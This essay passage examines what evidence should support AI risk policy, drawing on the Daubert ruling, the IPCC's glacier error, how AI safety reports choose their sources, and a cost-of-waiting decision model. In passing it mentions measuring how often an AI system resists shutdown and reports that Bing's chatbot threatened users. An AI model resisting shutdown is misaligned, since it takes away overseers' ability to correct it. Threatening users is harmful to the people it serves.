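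Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their families sued the drug company Merrell Dow, blaming Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that both mothers had taken. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight experts, including Shanna Swan, a statistician who led the section of California's health department that looks for causes of birth defects. They relied on animal and laboratory studies, the drug's chemical structure, and a reanalysis of data from the published studies. A federal appeals court rejected the reanalysis, partly because it had not been published or peer reviewed.

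In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), the Supreme Court overturned that decision. Under an older test, from a 1923 case about an early lie detector, judges admitted only methods that were generally accepted in their field. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the federal rules of evidence had replaced this test and that judges must now decide for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable. He suggested that they consider:

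- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether there are standards for using it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

No single factor decides the matter. Blackmun declined to require publication because published work isn't always reliable and good new ideas may not be in print yet. He added that some claims are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest" for a journal. But he thought scrutiny by other scientists increases the chance of finding a flaw in the method, so a judge can count publication in an expert's favour.

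He could be flexible because a trial has other checks. The opposing side cross-examines the expert and calls its own witnesses, so an unrefereed claim in court, unlike most blog posts, faces someone whose job is to attack it. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, describes the judge as a "gatekeeper". A gatekeeper decides what the jury may hear but leaves the jury to decide what to believe. Reading an argument is similarly different from believing it or acting on it.

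The families still lost. When the case went back to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski excluded their experts again in 1995, noting that none of them had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal and that they had done it for lawsuits. Publication was no longer compulsory, but its absence still hurt them. Kozinski also asked how strong the evidence would have to be. If a drug multiplies the rate of a birth defect by *R*, then among affected children whose mothers took it, the share who owe the defect to the drug is

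(*R* − 1) / *R*.

A family has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury, so *R* must be above 2. A drug that raised the rate by half would cause a third of these cases, and any family relying on that statistic alone would lose. A regulator could still sensibly take the drug off the market.

Blackmun's reasons for not requiring publication apply well to arguments about AI catastrophe, which are new and which many journals consider outside their scope. Those arguments would do much worse on his other factors. Nobody can directly test whether a superhuman AI would kill people, nobody knows the error rate of predictions about it, and experts disagree. A judge might well exclude a peer-reviewed estimate of the risk of extinction and admit an unpublished measurement of how often a particular AI system resists being shut down.

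### The climate panel and the year 2035

Cowen uses climate science as a model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long used some sources that have not been peer reviewed. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) explains that government reports and raw measurements of greenhouse gases or glaciers often never appear in refereed journals. The panel let its authors use such material as long as they checked its quality and made it available to reviewers.

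This led to a serious error in the panel's 2007 report. According to one passage, the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced the passage's sources. The panel had cited a report by the environmental charity WWF, which took the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article that relied on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The passage also predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. A Russian glaciologist had published those figures in 1996, but as a projection for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions by 2350.

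A table beside the passage contained a simpler mistake. It gave one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year, apparently because somebody had divided the distance by 21 years instead of 121. The glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, which is about 23 metres a year.

The chapter had gone through two rounds of review by experts and governments, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim about 2035 was. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures. It found that the panel had failed to check the claim against the scientific literature or take account of reviewers' comments (Deccan Herald, 2010). It also found weaknesses in how governments reviewed the drafts (The Hindu). The mistake was in the panel's volume about impacts, while many glaciologists were working on the volume about physical science. Georg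 Kaser, one of those glaciologists, thought a careful reading by a single colleague would have been enough to find the mistake.

This partly supports Cowen's view. The false date came from an unrefereed source, and specialists recognized it as absurd because they had refereed research on how fast glaciers melt. But the panel's own reviewers did much the same job as journal referees, and the date stayed in despite their comments. A rule against unrefereed sources would have excluded the date, but it would also have excluded a good deal of useful data.

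The council did not recommend such a rule. According to Scientific American, Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review committee, told reporters that unreviewed material was often relevant and appropriate, but that the panel should evaluate it properly and flag it in its reports. By the end of 2011 the IPCC had revised its procedures. Authors now give priority to peer-reviewed work. They can also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but have an extra responsibility to check them. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs and social media are never acceptable. The panel, which had been slow to deal with this error, also adopted a procedure for handling possible errors.

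If the same rules applied to AI, an assessment could not cite titotal's critique of *AI 2027* or Cowen's posts. It could probably cite METR's measurements, which a research institute published. Such rules are close to what Cowen wants, although they restrict only what an assessment can cite as evidence. If a blogger pointed out that 2,840 divided by 121 isn't 135, the panel would still have to correct the table.

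Cowen also credits journals with work that the panel does. Referees look at one paper at a time, so they can't sort a field's strong claims from its weak ones. The panel reads hundreds of papers and rates many findings by how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. People worried about AI could publish dozens of refereed papers and still lack a comparable assessment.

### How the International AI Safety Report chooses its sources

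The nearest equivalent for AI is a report that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Because the field was moving so fast, the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), openly used sources that had not been peer-reviewed. Its 75 experts judged each source by its contents, including whether it engaged with existing research and interpreted that research accurately. By that standard, a careful blog post could be a better source than a careless journal article.

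More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, to senior researchers including Acemoglu and Hinton, and to companies and civil society groups. Lifland and Hendrycks were among the informal reviewers. The writers then decided which changes to make, so no independent editor could insist on a correction.

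Much of the evidence has not been through a journal or a refereed conference. Of 93 consecutive references in the first chapter, 49 are to preprints, 25 to journal or conference papers, and 19 to company reports, working papers, web pages and similar material. These counts may overstate how much was never reviewed, because some of the preprints were later published, including a well-known paper about simulated people powered by AI that a refereed conference published in 2023. The chapter is mostly about how AI works and what it can do, so the proportions could differ in the chapters on risks.

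Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that came from an AI company or had mostly company authors. Of the same 93 references, 25 have this mark, which alerts readers to the authors' interests. Preprints get no equivalent mark.

They admit that the evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future AI, they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

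The United Nations' scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They objected that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They also wanted the panel's 40 members to declare their interests and show where they disagreed, instead of presenting a smooth consensus. Requiring peer review would not have fixed either problem, since companies can publish in journals too.

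American officials also receive a lot of research that hasn't been peer reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The research that commenters cited was split almost evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Federal policy doesn't make publication the test either. A 2025 executive order directs agencies to use "gold standard science" and lists unbiased peer review as one of its nine qualities, alongside reproducibility and openness about uncertainty.

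### How strong must the evidence for a rule be?

The policy debate has mostly been about what kind of evidence governments need, and much less about where it was published. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should wait until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider probabilities of an AI catastrophe meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

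Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that very high demands for evidence can stop people from ever collecting it. Companies know the most about their systems and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory than slow changes in society. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would get through nine flights 39% of the time.

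Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years demanding more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to look at who is asking for more evidence, but an interested party can still be right that the evidence is thin. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others, argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern about this article, because five of its 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose.

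Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules control how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 measures, including registering large models, reporting serious incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

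In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published a successor to the 2024 article, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in *Science*. They argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harms afterwards, and legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith. Casper and colleagues list many of the same measures, and both Bommasani and Casper helped write the 2026 safety report. The two camps therefore agree much more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies can build or sell.

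Someone would also have to judge when the evidence was strong enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. When two of the conference's committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

American courts have sometimes let regulators act on incomplete evidence and sometimes required them to show more. In 1976 an appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency reduce lead in petrol on incomplete evidence of harm. Congress had written a precautionary law, and the judges did not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene in workplaces because the responsible agency had not first shown that the existing level posed a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, however, the agency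 did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

### The cost of waiting

Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The UN panel similarly warned in July that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

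A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p*, and would cause a loss *L* unless the government takes a precaution that costs *C*. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the danger is real, and can then pay *C* to prevent the loss. But there is a chance *q* that a real danger will strike before the answer arrives. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average,

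*p* [(1 − *q*)*C* + *qL*].

Acting now is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* / [(1 − *q*)*C* + *qL*].

The table assumes that the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach for acting now to break even, if an official starts out thinking the danger has a 1% chance of being real.

| Chance that a real danger strikes first (*q*) | Probability of danger needed to act now | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1% |
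|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certainty | No finite amount is enough |
| 1% | 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 9.2% | 10 |
| 50% | 2% | 2 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 |

If there is no chance of waiting too long, the official should wait for proof. If the chance is 10%, the official needs evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Three independent refereed papers would be enough if each had the ratio of 3 used in earlier examples. If the chance is 50%, one such paper would be enough. The papers are equally strong evidence in every row, but the official needs fewer of them as the risk of waiting grows.

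Governments followed this reasoning on climate change, the field Cowen holds up as an example, and made their first commitments while the literature was still incomplete. In 1990 the IPCC said in its first report that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations for at least a decade. Governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992 anyway, and wrote into it that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

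The model also understates how probable the danger must be to justify acting now, because it assumes that the precaution works. If the precaution has only a 10% chance of preventing the loss, and *q* is still 10%, the required probability rises from 9.2% to 53%, and the required likelihood ratio from 10 to about 110. Weak evidence that a rule would help can therefore be as good a reason to hold back as weak evidence of danger. Korinek defended the economists' open letter by arguing that certainty would come too late, which concerns *q*, while Cochrane replied that policymakers didn't yet know what they were doing, which concerns whether the rules would work.

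Precautions can also do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier. The government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine apparently gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials had good reasons to worry, but they could have made the vaccine and stored it until they knew whether the virus was spreading. A badly chosen AI rule could similarly protect the largest companies from competition or delay useful medical research, and it might be hard to repeal.

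Process rules can partly solve this problem, and the model can include them. Suppose again that the precaution always works, and that the danger has a 5% chance of being real. When *q* is 10%, the threshold is 9.2%, so the government should wait. If reporting rules brought the answer sooner and cut *q* to 5%, the average cost of waiting would fall from about 0.55*C* to 0.30*C*. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to a quarter of the price of the full precaution to learn faster.

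Casper and colleagues think such rules would cost far less than that, since large developers have already promised to do several of the things the paper lists. Companies may fear that the reports will lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Reports that didn't persuade policymakers would also be worthless, since in the model all their value comes from a government reading them in time and being prepared to act.
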